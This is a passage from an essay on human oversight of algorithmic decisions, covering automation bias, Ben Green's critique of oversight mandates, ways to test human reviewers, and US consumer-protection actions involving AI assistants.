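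This makes deference a legal question too. Suppose a bank's staff reject 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score. Under the court's reasoning, the agency has probably made the decision, even though an employee entered each rejection. If staff reject only 60, after reading each file, they have probably made the decision themselves. The court didn't say where the line between these cases falls. The same reasoning could apply to European employers whose recruiters nearly always follow a screening tool.

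It could also lead a bank to encourage its staff to overrule the score more often, to show that they think for themselves. But people can overrule an AI often and still be bad at spotting its mistakes, as the people in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* were. A regulator should therefore look at which scores staff overrule and what happened to those loans, as well as how many they overrule.

### Can human oversight excuse a flawed system?

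Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies and made two objections. First, people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require, because they struggle to tell good recommendations from bad ones. Second, requiring oversight gives a false sense of security, so governments adopt flawed systems they would otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the mistake.

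Green wants a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all before it adopts one, and to provide evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. He then wants the public to be able to review the plan and approve or reject it. He doesn't conclude that governments should remove the human and let the algorithm decide.

The experiments support his first objection only in part. People often oversee AI badly, but the students in Tao and colleagues' experiment became much better at rejecting flawed suggestions when they had to give reasons. The legal scholar Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), accepts that human overseers are unreliable but thinks institutions can compensate, for example by making overseers justify their decisions and having several people decide together. Legislatures and courts already treat officials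 this way, since nobody assumes an individual judge will always be right.

A human reviewer can also be useful without catching many errors. If a benefits agency wrongly records a woman as dead, she needs an official with the power to correct the record, and the official can see the mistake as soon as they meet. The evidence on automation bias mostly concerns people who approve thousands of recommendations a week, which is a very different job from reviewing the few decisions that people appeal.

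Green's demand for evidence has drawbacks too. A small agency may be unable to run a trial of its reviewers, and delay does harm if the algorithm is better than the officials it would advise. But the main test needn't be expensive. The agency could mix some old cases with known outcomes, including some the algorithm got wrong, into its reviewers' ordinary work. If the reviewers rejected as many good recommendations as bad ones, the agency would learn, before relying on its safeguard, that it doesn't work. This doesn't answer Green's second objection, because an agency that wants the system may never run the test unless the law requires it.

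### Consumer protection in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 14, so authorities have turned to older consumer-protection laws. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations, relying on its power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. The same month, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. The courts have not yet ruled on those allegations, and a subpoena is not a finding of wrongdoing.

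These laws apply well to some causes of mistaken deference. If a company advertises its assistant as more accurate than it is, or disguises paid recommendations as neutral advice, it may be deceiving customers about how far to trust the assistant. The unfairness rule can also cover some serious harms that customers can't reasonably avoid, even if the company makes no false claim.

Consumer-protection law doesn't give people a general right to have a human review an AI's decision, and it doesn't require companies to show that users can spot an assistant's mistakes. Suppose a company says prominently and truthfully that its assistant is sometimes wrong. A user follows a confident answer about her lease without checking it and loses her deposit. She has over-relied on the assistant, but it would be hard to show the company deceived her.
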